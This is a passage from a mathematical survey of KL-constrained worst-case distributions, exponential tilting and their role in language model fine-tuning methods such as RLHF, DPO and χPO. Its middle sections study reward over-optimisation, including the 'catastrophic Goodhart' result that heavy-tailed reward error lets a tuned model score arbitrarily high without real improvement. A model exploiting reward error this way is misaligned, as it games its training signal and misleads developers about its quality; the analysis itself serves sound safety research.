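Hansen and colleagues show how to convert between the penalised and budgeted versions. The penalised value is the maximum over ρ of the budgeted worst case minus βρ. The budgeted worst case is the minimum over β of the penalised value plus βρ. A budget therefore has a matching penalty, but the match holds only for a particular score. If the scores in the example are doubled at β = 1, the penalised adversary moves 2.838 nats from p instead of 0.333, whereas a budgeted adversary halves η and keeps the same distribution.

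The two versions can also rank decisions differently. Suppose one policy has the harms in our example, and another always causes a harm of 0.5. At a penalty of 1 per nat, the first looks better because its penalised value is 0.297. With a budget of 0.333 nats, it looks worse because its worst case is 0.630. The penalised version also ranks the constant policy first, but only when the penalty is below about 0.69. A penalty chosen to match a budget for one policy may not match it for a very different policy, so it would be a mistake to reuse the penalty without checking the implied KL divergence.

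Financial mathematicians use both the penalty and the budget versions as measures of risk. For a position whose possible losses are the scores, the entropic risk measure is Λ(η)/η, which actuaries call the exponential premium. It is the largest value of expected loss minus the KL penalty. Doubling the position more than doubles this risk, from 0.297 to 1.723 in the example at η = 1. The budgeted worst case exactly doubles, as the axioms for a "coherent" risk measure require. Breuer and Csiszár (2013) define model risk as the negative of the lowest expected payoff over a set of distributions, and note that every coherent measure has this form for some convex set.

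The distinction matters to an insurer who holds many independent risks. Knispel and Föllmer (2011), in *Entropic Risk Measures*, study a coherent version of the entropic measure and its behaviour when such risks are pooled. For n identical independent risks, the log-partition function of the total is nΛ(η). The entropic risk is then nΛ(η)/η, so the charge per policy does not fall however many policies the insurer sells. Under a budget, the worst-case loss per policy is

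min over η > 0 of (ρ/n + Λ(η))/η,

as if each policy had only ρ/n nats. With ρ = 0.333, it falls from 0.630 for a single policy to 0.155 for each of a hundred, not far above the mean of 0.12. The coherent measure rewards pooling because the whole portfolio shares one budget. An adversary with a separate budget for every policy would remove that benefit.

### Small budgets

When ρ is small, the mean and variance of the score nearly determine the worst case. Let m and σ² be the mean and variance under p. For small η, Λ(η) is approximately ηm + η²σ²/2, so the dual becomes

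min over η > 0 of m + ρ/η + ησ²/2.

The minimum is at η = √(2ρ)/σ, and the worst case is approximately

m + √(2ρσ²).

If the score is normally distributed, the expansion of Λ has no further terms, so the formula is exact for every budget. Otherwise the next term in the formula is ρκ/(3σ²), where κ is the average cubed deviation of the score from its mean. In the example, σ² is 0.166 and κ is 0.299.

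| Budget ρ (nats) | Mean and variance only | With the κ term | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.138 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| 0.01 | 0.178 | 0.184 | 0.183 |
| 0.1 | 0.302 | 0.362 | 0.358 |
| 0.333 | 0.452 | 0.652 | 0.630 |

The simple formula is accurate at a KL budget of a hundredth of a nat, but at a third of a nat it misses about a third of the increase. It underestimates because rare, very harmful outputs skew the scores upward. Anyone using it to certify that a model is safe should therefore include the κ term or solve the dual directly.

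The increase grows as the square root of ρ, so a small budget has a larger effect than its size suggests. *Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models* finds the same square-root growth in the expected loss of decisions about networks. The coefficient of the square root becomes very large when a network is close to breaking into fragments, so a tiny error in the weights on parameter values can undermine the decision.

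*Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems* (2013) develops such expansions for systems driven by repeated independent draws. If the adversary must use the same altered distribution for every draw, the exact optimisation is hard, but the first few terms of the expansion can still be computed.

### One budget for many prompts

A language model has a separate distribution over outputs for each prompt. Suppose prompt x occurs with frequency w(x), and the limit applies to the average KL divergence:

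Σ w(x) KL(q_x||p_x) ≤ ρ,

where p_x and q_x are the original and reweighted distributions for that prompt. The Lagrangian is then a weighted sum of separate problems, one per prompt, all with the same multiplier β. Each q_x is therefore a tilt of p_x with the same strength η = 1/β. The dual is

min over η > 0 of (ρ + Σ w(x)Λ_x(η))/η,

where Λ_x is the log-partition function for prompt x. Only the normalising constant differs from prompt to prompt.

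An extra nat of KL divergence raises a prompt's average score at a rate of 1/η, where η is the tilt strength. If the strengths differed between prompts, the adversary could therefore do better by moving budget from strongly tilted prompts to weakly tilted ones until the rates were equal.

In this example, two prompts are equally common. The first is our usual example, and the second has a harmless output with probability 0.99 and an output of score 1 with probability 0.01. The average KL budget is 0.171 nats.

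| | Strength, first prompt | Strength, second prompt | KL, first prompt | KL, second prompt | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.010 | 0.328 |
| Equal separate budgets | 0.82 | 2.51 | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.282 |

Under the shared budget, nearly all the change occurs on the first prompt, whose scores vary more. For small budgets, each prompt's KL divergence is roughly η²/2 times the variance of its score. A limit on the average KL divergence therefore does little to protect the prompts whose harm varies most.

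Hansen and colleagues similarly give the adversary one discounted KL budget for the whole future, and it can use more of that budget when the decision-maker is vulnerable. The multiplier stays constant even when they track the unused budget from moment to moment. Kim and Sreenath instead give the adversary a separate budget at every state and action, so they can solve the problem one step at a time but need a different η at each step.

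The adversary would be even stronger if it could change how often each prompt occurs. The limit would then apply to the joint distribution of prompts and outputs. The adversary would still tilt each p_x, but it would also multiply each prompt's frequency by that prompt's normalising constant Z_x(η) and rescale. At η = 1 the first prompt's share would rise from 50% to about 57%. Allouah and colleagues exclude this because their limit applies to an average over a fixed set of prompts.

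### How large a budget, and how much pessimism

All of this takes ρ as given, and the theory is little help in choosing it. Hu and Hong concede that there may be no practical guidelines. For distributions on finitely many values, they cite a way to choose ρ from data so that the distributions within the budget form a statistical confidence set, but they had no similar method for continuous distributions.

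They do give a sense of scale. If a cost H has a worst-case average of at most zero under a budget ρ, then by the dual the average of exp(ηH) under p is at most exp(-ρ) for some positive η. Since exp(ηH) exceeds 1 whenever H is positive, the probability that H is positive is also at most exp(-ρ). A budget of about 3.0 nats therefore limits the chance of exceeding zero cost to 5%, and a budget of 0.5 nats limits it to 61%. The bound can be very loose. In our example it limits the probability of a score above 0.630 to 72%, when the true figure is 10%. It also translates ρ into a tolerance for risk, not an estimate of how wrong the model is likely to be.

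Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, recommend detection error probabilities for this purpose. A hypothetical statistician uses a likelihood ratio to guess whether a limited sample came from the original model or the worst case. The detection error probability is the chance of a wrong guess, averaged over the two possibilities. If it is close to one half, the data could not have ruled out the worst case, so guarding against it is reasonable. A probability close to zero means the decision-maker is guarding against a model that the data would already have ruled out.

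For p and its tilt of strength 1, ten replies give an error probability of about 14%, so someone who has seen only ten replies has good reason to worry about a budget of 0.333 nats. After a hundred replies, the probability is below 0.2%. This seems to me the best available way to set the budget when it represents ignorance about p, because it ties ρ to the amount of evidence. It doesn't help when an opponent can actually change the distribution, because the relevant limit is then what the opponent can do.

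The economist Christopher Sims objected to the whole approach in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001). He argued that planning for the worst case is a shortcut, not an improvement on assigning probabilities to the alternatives and maximising expected utility. Someone who works out a new worst case for each set of choices may act in ways that fit no single set of beliefs. A bookmaker could then offer that person a series of bets that together are certain to lose money.

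Hansen and colleagues provide a partial reply. When the decision-maker and the opponent can swap the order in which they choose, the robust decision is also the best one for somebody who believes the worst-case distribution, so the decision-maker behaves like an ordinary Bayesian with pessimistic beliefs. They also show that planning everything at the start and choosing step by step lead to the same decisions. This answers the charge of inconsistency within one problem. But the worst-case distribution depends on the utility function and the available choices, so a second problem may call for different beliefs, and Sims's objection concerned sequences of such problems.

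Sims also complained that robust monetary policy guarded against minor errors but ignored major ones. The applications he reviewed allowed for mistakes in the details of approximately linear models but left out the zero lower bound on interest rates and the danger of a deflationary spiral. Hansen and colleagues' adversary has much more freedom than one who can only adjust a few coefficients. Even so, a larger budget ρ would not fully meet the complaint, because no finite KL budget lets the adversary give positive probability to an event that has zero probability under the original model.

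The objection that robust methods are too pessimistic is easier to answer, because a small budget excludes the most extreme cases. Kim and Sreenath note that robust training often uses only the worst of m equally likely samples, which amounts to a KL divergence of log m. For 20 samples that is 3.0 nats, far above a budget of 0.333. Their tilted average gives bad samples more weight without discarding the others. Their method outperformed other robust training methods when the simulated physics changed, and it preserved performance under the original physics.

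Sims wanted to use worst-case calculations "as a tool for assessing uncertainty, not as a replacement for assessing uncertainty". *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) uses Hansen and Sargent's KL neighbourhood in this way. A statistician first makes a decision by ordinary Bayesian methods, then computes how much its expected loss could vary if the probabilities behind it were slightly wrong.

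## When the optimal reweighting is not an exponential tilt

The results so far rest on five conditions. Together they guarantee that an exponential tilt gives the highest average score within a KL budget:

- The objective is linear in q, as an average score is.
- The limit applies to KL(q||p), not to KL(p||q) or some other distance.
- Every reweighting of p is allowed.
- The log-partition function Λ(η) is finite at the strengths the argument uses.
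- The budget ρ binds, so the best q uses all of it.

When one of them fails, the best distribution may have a different form, or there may be no best distribution at all.

### Budgets that are too large

A budget stops binding once it is large enough for q to put all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs. If these outputs have total probability P under p, this takes log(1/P) nats, which is 4.605 in the example with scores 0, 1 and 3. Just below this limit, the tilt is still optimal. A tilt of strength 5 uses 4.600 nats and puts probability 0.9996 on the rare output.

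At a budget of 4.605 nats, no finite tilting strength reaches the optimum. *Measuring Distribution Model Risk* (Breuer and Csiszár, 2013) shows that from this budget upward, p restricted to its top-scoring outputs and rescaled is optimal. If several outputs tie for the top score, a larger budget also lets q favour some of them over others without changing the expected score, so the best distribution is no longer unique.

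This happens easily with yes-or-no scores. If a classifier flags one reply in a million as harmful, a budget of 13.8 nats is enough to make every reply a flagged one. If a score instead approaches a maximum without reaching it, P is zero and every finite budget binds.

### Heavy-tailed scores

With infinitely many outputs, the average of exp(ηv) under p may be infinite for every positive η. Breuer and Csiszár prove that, in that case, any positive budget allows an average score as high as we like.

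Suppose the score is at least 1 and exceeds each t ≥ 1 with probability 1/t³, so its average is 1.5. We pick a high threshold t and raise the probability of exceeding it to 10/t, keeping relative probabilities unchanged among outputs that score above t and among the rest.

| Threshold t | Probability of exceeding t, before | After | Average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 10^-9 | 10^-2 | 16.5 | 0.15 |
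| 10^6 | 10^-18 | 10^-5 | 16.5 | 0.0003 |
| 10^9 | 10^-27 | 10^-8 | 16.5 | 0.0000004 |

Raising the probability that v > t to c/t adds at least about c to the average score and uses roughly (c/t) log(1/P(v > t)) nats of KL divergence. In a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t grows, however large we make c. A KL penalty does not help either, because the average score minus the penalty has no upper limit.

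In an intermediate case, the average of exp(ηv) is finite up to some strength η and infinite beyond it. For example, if the score v has a density proportional to exp(-v)/v³ for v ≥ 1, the strongest tilt that exists has strength 1. This tilt cancels the exponential and leaves the density 2/v³, under which the average score is 2. Its KL divergence from the original distribution is 0.483 nats, and Λ(1) is 1.517.

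Now take a budget of 1.483 nats. The KL-budget dual gives a highest average of (1.483 + 1.517)/1 = 3, but no distribution reaches it. By Kullback's identity, a distribution q with an average of 3 has

KL(q||p) = KL(q||tilt) + 3 - 1.517 = KL(q||tilt) + 1.483,

which exceeds the budget unless q is the tilt, and the tilt's average is only 2. We can still come as close to 3 as we like. The tilt is itself heavy-tailed, so moving a sliver of its probability to extreme scores raises the average while hardly changing KL(q||tilt).

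*Almost Worst Case Distributions in Multiple Priors Models* (2015) finds the same pattern for a wide class of distances. Either a worst-case distribution exists for every budget, or one exists below a critical budget but not above it. The critical budget here is 0.483 nats. Above it, the near-optimal distributions cluster around the strength-1 tilt. An analyst can still compute the worst-case average in that range, but has no single worst-case distribution to examine.

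### Heavy-tailed errors in a reward

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies this to language models fine-tuned on a learned reward, which it models as true utility plus an error. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, then for any reward level and any positive KL budget, some fine-tuned model has an average reward above that level and stays within the budget. The proof reweights whole texts according to their reward, as in the table above.

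If true utility is light-tailed, its average can rise only slightly when the divergence is small. The reward can therefore go to infinity while true utility is no better than the original model's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

They also prove that if error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper bound, then the tilt's average utility grows without limit as the KL penalty goes to zero. This can fail without independence. If large errors occur only in replies of middling quality, selecting for extreme rewards picks out middling replies.

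The theorem shows that bad models with low divergence exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A model that produced the best of these 1% of the time would diverge by about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. These results are somewhat reassuring about those two models, though a light-tailed reward only suggests that its error is light-tailed too.

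A model with a length limit has finitely many possible outputs, so strictly speaking its scores cannot be heavy-tailed. Λ(η) is finite at every strength, the tilt is optimal again, and the average cannot exceed the top score. But a small budget can still raise the average enormously. Suppose we add to our three-output example a fourth output with probability 10^-9 and a score of one million. This raises the original average only from 0.120 to 0.121. With a budget of 0.01 nats, the tilt raises the fourth output's probability to 0.0008 and the average score to about 795, while the approximation from the mean and variance predicts only 4.6. Without the fourth output, the same budget gives an average of 0.183.

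So for real models we need to compare the scores of rare outputs with log(1/p), where p is the output's probability. Here the score is a million and log(1/p) is about 21. In the reward-model search, a text with log(1/p) of about 1,340 gained only two or three points.

Bounding the reward removes the problem, but Kwa and colleagues point out that this can distort the goal. For example, clipping a trading program's rewards can make a large loss and a ruinous one receive the same reward.

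### Other measures of distance

Many alternatives to KL(q||p) have the form Σ p(y) f(L(y)), where L = q/p is the likelihood ratio and f is convex. To maximise the average score minus β times such a divergence, we set the derivative with respect to each L(y) to zero, with a multiplier c that keeps the total probability at 1:

v(y) - c = β f'(L(y)).

For KL(q||p), f(L) is L log L, and solving for L gives the exponential tilt. For KL(p||q), f(L) is -log L and the solution is

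q(y) = β p(y) / (c - v(y)),

with c above the highest score. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, prove that this is the unique optimum when p gives every output some probability.

The chi-squared divergence has f(L) = (L - 1)²/2, which gives

q(y) = p(y) × max(0, 1 + (v(y) - c)/β).

The ratio now rises in a straight line with the score, and outputs with low enough scores disappear.

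Breuer and Csiszár obtain all three from one family of power divergences, in which the ratio is (1 + (α - 1)x)^(1/(α - 1)) for a linear function x of the score. The family gives KL(p||q) at α = 0 and chi-squared at α = 2. The ratio becomes exponential as α approaches 1, which is why *What's in a ball?* (2015), a study of worst-case expectations, describes KL divergence as a limiting case.

If the constraint is a cap on the ratio, q/p ≤ 1/a, the optimal q gives the highest-scoring outputs as much probability as the cap allows, then the next highest, until the total reaches 1. This keeps the top-scoring fraction a of p and discards the rest. When the scores are losses, banks call the resulting average expected shortfall. Breuer and Csiszár doubt that the cap suits model error, because it allows distributions that differ so much from p that no plausible estimation mistake would produce them.

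To compare these rules, we can ask each for the nearest distribution to p with an average score of 0.630.

| Limit on | Ordinary | Odd | Rare | Increase in rare output | KL(q\|\|p) (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(p\|\|q) | 0.720 | 0.106 | 0.175 | 17.5 times | 0.356 |
| KL(q\|\|p) | 0.669 | 0.182 | 0.149 | 14.9 times | 0.333 |
| Chi-squared | 0.568 | 0.334 | 0.099 | 9.9 times | 0.402 |
| Largest ratio | 0.475 | 0.472 | 0.052 | 5.2 times | 0.566 |

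Further down the table, the increase comes less from the rare answer and more from the odd one. The differences grow with the size of the move. At an average of 1.5, the chi-squared solution never gives the ordinary answer and gives the odd one 75% of the time, while the tilt still gives the ordinary answer 38% of the time. For very small moves, the two KL divergences and chi-squared give nearly the same distribution.

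The choice of divergence matters most for extreme scores. In the heavy-tailed example, raising the probability of a score above 1,000 from 10^-9 to 0.01 gives a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 50,000. A chi-squared divergence of D allows the average to rise by at most √(2D) standard deviations, so the worst case is finite whenever the variance is finite.

A limit on KL(p||q) is much weaker, since q can then put probability on outputs that p never produces. Giving 5% of the probability to a new output with a score of 10 takes log(1/0.95), or 0.051 nats, and raises the average in our example to 0.614. If the score has no upper bound, the worst case is infinite, even when the score is normally distributed.

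Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move between outputs. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) explains that, under a Wasserstein penalty, the optimum replaces each draw x with the output y that maximises v(y) minus the penalty for moving from x to y. Suppose the distance is 1 from ordinary to odd, 1 from odd to rare and 2 from ordinary to rare, with a penalty of 1.6 per unit. Every odd answer then becomes a rare one and the ordinary answers do not change, giving probabilities of 0.90 for ordinary, 0 for odd and 0.10 for rare. Unlike a KL penalty, this rule needs a meaningful distance between texts.

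### The case for chi-squared limits on language models

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that a KL penalty is too weak for fine-tuning on a learned reward. Developers often fit the reward to human comparisons of replies drawn from p. Its error e(y) should therefore be small on average under p, but fine-tuning uses the reward on replies drawn from q. If ε is the root-mean-square error under p, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

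average of |e| under q ≤ ε √(1 + 2D),

where D is the chi-squared divergence of q from p. A chi-squared penalty thus charges for the loss of accuracy itself. A few nats of KL divergence can make a rare reply a thousand times more common, and the data say little about rare replies.

For scores between 0 and 1 and a penalty coefficient β of 0.1, the largest ratio of reweighted to original probability is of order exp(10), or about 22,000, under a KL penalty and of order 11 under a chi-squared penalty.

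Huang and colleagues illustrate the danger with four possible replies. A reliable reply has probability 1/2 and true reward 1/2. Two rare replies have probability 1/(2n) each, one with true reward 1 and the other with 0. A poor reply, with true reward 0, has the remaining probability. With n = 1,000 comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare reply appears in the data, in which case the fitted model may swap their rewards. At β = 0.05, tilting by the swapped rewards produces the rare reply whose true reward is 0 96% of the time.

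Their method, χPO, penalises the sum of the chi-squared and KL divergences; the KL term keeps every probability above zero. It gives the worthless reply 0.5% of the time and the reliable one over 99%. With the KL penalty alone, a larger β would make the rare, worthless reply less likely, but it would also make the poor reply more likely, and no β gets the reliable reply above about 94%.

They then compared χPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common fine-tuning method based on the KL penalty, by using each to train a billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline.

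| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO is clearly harder to ruin. But the same β means a stronger penalty in χPO, which adds a second divergence to the first, and its models did stay much closer to the original in KL divergence. With each method at its best setting, the difference is 0.7 points, which is within the noise. The experiment therefore supports chi-squared as protection against a badly chosen β more than as a way to a better model.

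There is also a theoretical reply, from Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*. They keep the KL penalty but lower each estimated reward by an allowance for uncertainty, which is larger where data are scarce. The data then need to cover only the outputs that the best model would give, which is the advantage Huang and colleagues claimed for chi-squared. The two groups measure performance differently, since Zhao and colleagues include the KL penalty and Huang and colleagues count only the reward. Computing a suitable allowance for a large language model is also hard, and χPO was designed to avoid that step.

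*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) objects that the guarantee for χPO assumes the compared replies came from the reference model, while public datasets often contain replies from many other models, including GPT-4. The guarantee doesn't apply to those datasets.

*SquareχPO* (2025) extends the chi-squared approach to private and corrupted preference data. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead uses a nonconvex f-divergence and also reports less over-optimisation than DPO, so chi-squared is not the only divergence that helps.

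### Nonlinear objectives, extra constraints and restricted models

Some goals are not averages. Suppose an adversary wants at least one of ten replies to be the rare output. If r is the probability of the rare output, the chance of success is 1 - (1 - r)^10, which is not linear in r. With a KL penalty, the optimum is still a tilt, but the score is now the derivative of the objective at the optimum itself:

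q(y) ∝ p(y) exp(g(y)/β), where g is the derivative of the objective at q.

Here g is 10(1 - r)^9 for the rare output and zero for the others. Since g and r depend on each other, we have to solve for a fixed point. At β = 1 the solution is r = 0.134, which gives a 76% chance of success, compared with 10% under p.

Repeating the calculation does not find the fixed point. At r = 0.01, the derivative is 9.1 and the tilt sends r to 0.99. There the derivative is almost zero, and the next tilt sends r back to 0.01. The iteration does converge if each step moves r only a fifth of the way to its new value. This objective is concave, so the fixed point is the unique optimum, but other objectives can have several fixed points, some of them poor. A model owner faces a nonlinear problem of this kind when a copier adapts to the model's outputs.

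If the extra constraints are linear, the optimum is still an exponential tilt. Each constraint adds a score with its own multiplier, so the optimum is proportional to p(y) exp(η₁v₁(y) + η₂v₂(y) + ...). In our example with β = 1, suppose the odd answer must keep its original probability of 0.09. The multiplier for this constraint lowers the odd answer's effective score from 1 to 0.19, and the tilted probabilities become 0.744, 0.090 and 0.166. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* also derives a tilt in an economic version of the problem, where a planner changes how job opportunities are spread among workers while holding their mean fixed.

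A neural network may be unable to represent the tilt. With a KL penalty, any other distribution q falls short of the maximum by β KL(q||tilt), so the best model in a restricted class is the one with the smallest KL(q||tilt).

Suppose a model can change how often it gives the rare output but cannot distinguish the ordinary answer from the odd one. At β = 1, the objective is highest when the model gives the rare output with probability 0.156. The objective is then 0.251, compared with 0.297 for the full tilt, and the difference of 0.046 equals the model's divergence from the tilt. Nobody can compute this shortfall exactly for real networks, and theorems about fine-tuning usually assume it is zero. For example, the guarantee for χPO requires that some setting of the network's weights reproduces the optimal distribution exactly.

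## The tilt as the target of language model fine-tuning, 2016 to 2026

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further so that its outputs earn a higher reward. The standard objective is the reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. By the Donsker-Varadhan formula, the model that maximizes this objective is the original model tilted by the reward. The penalty was in use for several years before most of its users thought of it in terms of tilting.

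### A penalty borrowed from control theory

KL control is a branch of control theory in which an agent seeks reward while staying close to a prior way of behaving. *Sequence Tutor* (2016) applied it to models that generate sequences. The prior p was a model already trained on data, and the new model q had to maximise

(average reward under q)/c - KL(q||p).

Dividing the reward by c has the same effect as charging c per nat.

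Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used this penalty on GPT-2 with a reward learned from people. Labellers picked the best of four continuations of a text, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trained the language model on the modified reward

v(y) - β log(q(y)/p(y)),

whose average under q is the penalised objective. The penalty kept the outputs varied and within the range where the reward model was reliable. It also did part of the task itself, because the labellers judged only style and something else had to keep the text coherent and on topic. After 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the tuned model to the original 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description.

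Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. A given reward and β have only one tilt, so some of these runs must not have reached it, unless their reward models differed. Because of this variation, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during some runs, by at most 2% at a time, to bring the divergence to a chosen value such as 8 nats, which in effect turned the penalty into a budget.

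### The reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) wrote in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the reason for the KL penalty was still not widely understood. Without the penalty, the model that maximises the reward gives only the highest-scoring output, or a few outputs if they tie. This happens even if the reward is perfect, and people rarely want a model that always gives the same reply.

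With the penalty, the target is the tilt of strength 1/β. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as a Bayesian posterior, with the original model as the prior and exp(v/β) as the likelihood. In the three-output example, suppose the scores 0, 1 and 3 are rewards and β = 1. Suppose also that a judge accepts a reply with probability exp(v - 3), which is 5% for the ordinary answer, 14% for the odd one and 100% for the rare one. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities of the three answers given acceptance are 0.669, 0.182 and 0.149, the same as in the tilt.

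Any model q falls short of the best possible objective by β KL(q||tilt), so training amounts to approximating this posterior. Statisticians call this kind of approximation variational inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for AI agents, treating an agent's whole trajectory as the output.

This view separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it, and either step can go wrong on its own. It also covers absolute rules. For example, to forbid curse words, we give every reply that contains one a likelihood of zero and rescale the probabilities of the rest.

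Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning. Maximising reward alone ruins the model, while some methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning get comparable results. It is therefore important to limit how far the model moves, but this does not require an explicit penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that a penalty often gives much the same result as stopping once the model has moved a set distance. A run that stops early may be far from the posterior for its β.

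Bai and colleagues (2022) found that average reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence throughout training, a pattern that Korbak and colleagues also mention but that their theory did not explain. The small-budget formula from robust control has the same square-root form and would explain the pattern if the model stays close to a tilt whose strength grows during training.

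### Recovering the reward from the tilt

A tilt can also be inverted. If a model q is the tilt of p by an unknown reward, the two models together reveal that reward. Taking logarithms of the tilt and solving for v gives

v(y) = β log(q(y)/p(y)) + βΛ(1/β).

The last term involves a sum over all possible replies, which nobody can compute for a real model. But it is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

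v(y₁) - v(y₂) = β log(q(y₁)/p(y₁)) - β log(q(y₂)/p(y₂)).

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built their method, DPO, on this cancellation. They assumed the Bradley-Terry model of human choice, in which a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability s(v(y₁) - v(y₂)), where s(x) = 1/(1 + exp(-x)). The probability depends only on the difference in rewards, so we can write it in terms of q and p alone. DPO then fits q to the recorded choices by minimising the average of

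-log s( β log(q(winner)/p(winner)) - β log(q(loser)/p(loser)) ).

In the example, the log-ratios of the tilt are -0.297 for ordinary, 0.703 for odd and 2.703 for rare. They differ by 1 between ordinary and odd and by 2 between odd and rare, as the rewards do. People should therefore prefer odd to ordinary 73% of the time and rare to odd 88% of the time. Training with DPO on enough comparisons in these proportions produces the tilt without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

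Each training step makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, and gives more weight to pairs that the current model ranks wrongly. At the start q equals p, so every pair has a weight of one half. Once the model's implied reward is 3 higher for the winner than for the loser, the weight is below 0.05. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weighting could ruin the model.

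Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes neither the comparisons nor the tilt, so it does no harm that the comparisons cannot reveal it. Having few comparisons is a bigger problem. The rare answer should beat the ordinary one 95% of the time, so it has about a 60% chance of winning all of ten comparisons. If it does, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios grows, however large the gap becomes and whatever the value of β. Only early stopping, or other comparisons that pull the opposite way, will then keep the model near p. This may partly explain why DPO did so badly after repeated passes through the data in the χPO experiments.

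In tests with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO controlled sentiment better than reinforcement learning and matched or beat it at summarization and single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simplicity and more stable training as DPO's main advantages.

### Adding a safety constraint

A developer may want a more helpful model that is also safer than the original by a set margin. Let g(y) be a safety score with average G under p, and require its average under q to be at least G + b. As with any linear constraint, the solution is a tilt with a second score:

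q(y) ∝ p(y) exp( (v(y) + μg(y))/β ).

We still need to find the multiplier μ. For any μ of zero or more, the Donsker-Varadhan formula gives an upper bound on the constrained objective,

D(μ) = β log( average under p of exp( (v + μ(g - G - b))/β ) ).

The lowest bound equals the constrained optimum if some model strictly satisfies the constraint. D is convex, and its slope is the average safety score under the tilt minus the required G + b. The minimum is therefore at the μ where this average equals G + b, or at μ = 0 if the constraint already holds there.

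Suppose the rare answer is unsafe despite its high reward. If g is -1 for that answer and 0 for the others, with β = 1 and b = 0, the tuned model may give the unsafe answer at most 1% of the time, which is the original model's rate.

| Multiplier μ | D(μ) | Probability of the rare answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.297 | 0.149 | 0.630 |
| 1 | 0.208 | 0.061 | 0.383 |
| 2.86 | 0.174 | 0.010 | 0.242 |
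| 4 | 0.178 | 0.003 | 0.223 |

The minimum is at 2.86. The tuned model still doubles the average reward of the original, almost entirely by giving the odd answer more often.

Earlier methods trained the model for one value of μ, measured its safety, adjusted μ and trained again. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the inventors of χPO) observed that D depends only on the original model, so μ can be found before training. The method draws replies from the original model, scores each for helpfulness and safety, and finds μ by minimising D on those scores. It then trains the model once with v + μg as the reward, using DPO on artificial comparisons. The winner of each comparison is chosen at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities for that reward.

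The tests used a seven-billion-parameter Alpaca model with β = 0.1, and μ was found from 128 replies to each of 1,000 prompts. The same replies can also be used to predict how much safer each trained model should be than the original.

| Multiplier μ | Predicted gain in safety score | Measured gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | -1.42 | -1.48 to -0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
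| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

The predictions are impressive for a method in which all planning happens before any training. Six of the eight are within the measured interval, one of them right at its edge. In the other two cases, the model was safer than predicted.

However, it does not show that the trained models reached the full tilt. At β = 0.1, one extra point of score multiplies a reply's weight by exp(10), or about 22,000, so each prompt's estimate depends mostly on the best few of its 128 replies. The prediction describes a tilt of this sample, whose KL divergence from the sample cannot exceed log 128, or 4.85 nats. Huang and colleagues found that with fewer than about 100 replies per prompt the estimated μ was too high, especially for demanding margins.

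Each model took about 15 hours to train on one graphics processor, compared with a reported 20 hours per run for an earlier constrained method on a faster processor. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the method gave the best safety of those compared at any given level of helpfulness. All the experiments used a single constraint. It applies to the average over prompts, so the model can become less safe on some prompts if it becomes safer on others.

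A second version needs no separate score models. It trains one model with DPO for helpfulness and another for safety, then uses their log-ratios to the original model as the two scores. It did slightly worse, and Huang and colleagues attributed this to the log-ratios predicting people's preferences less accurately than dedicated score models do.

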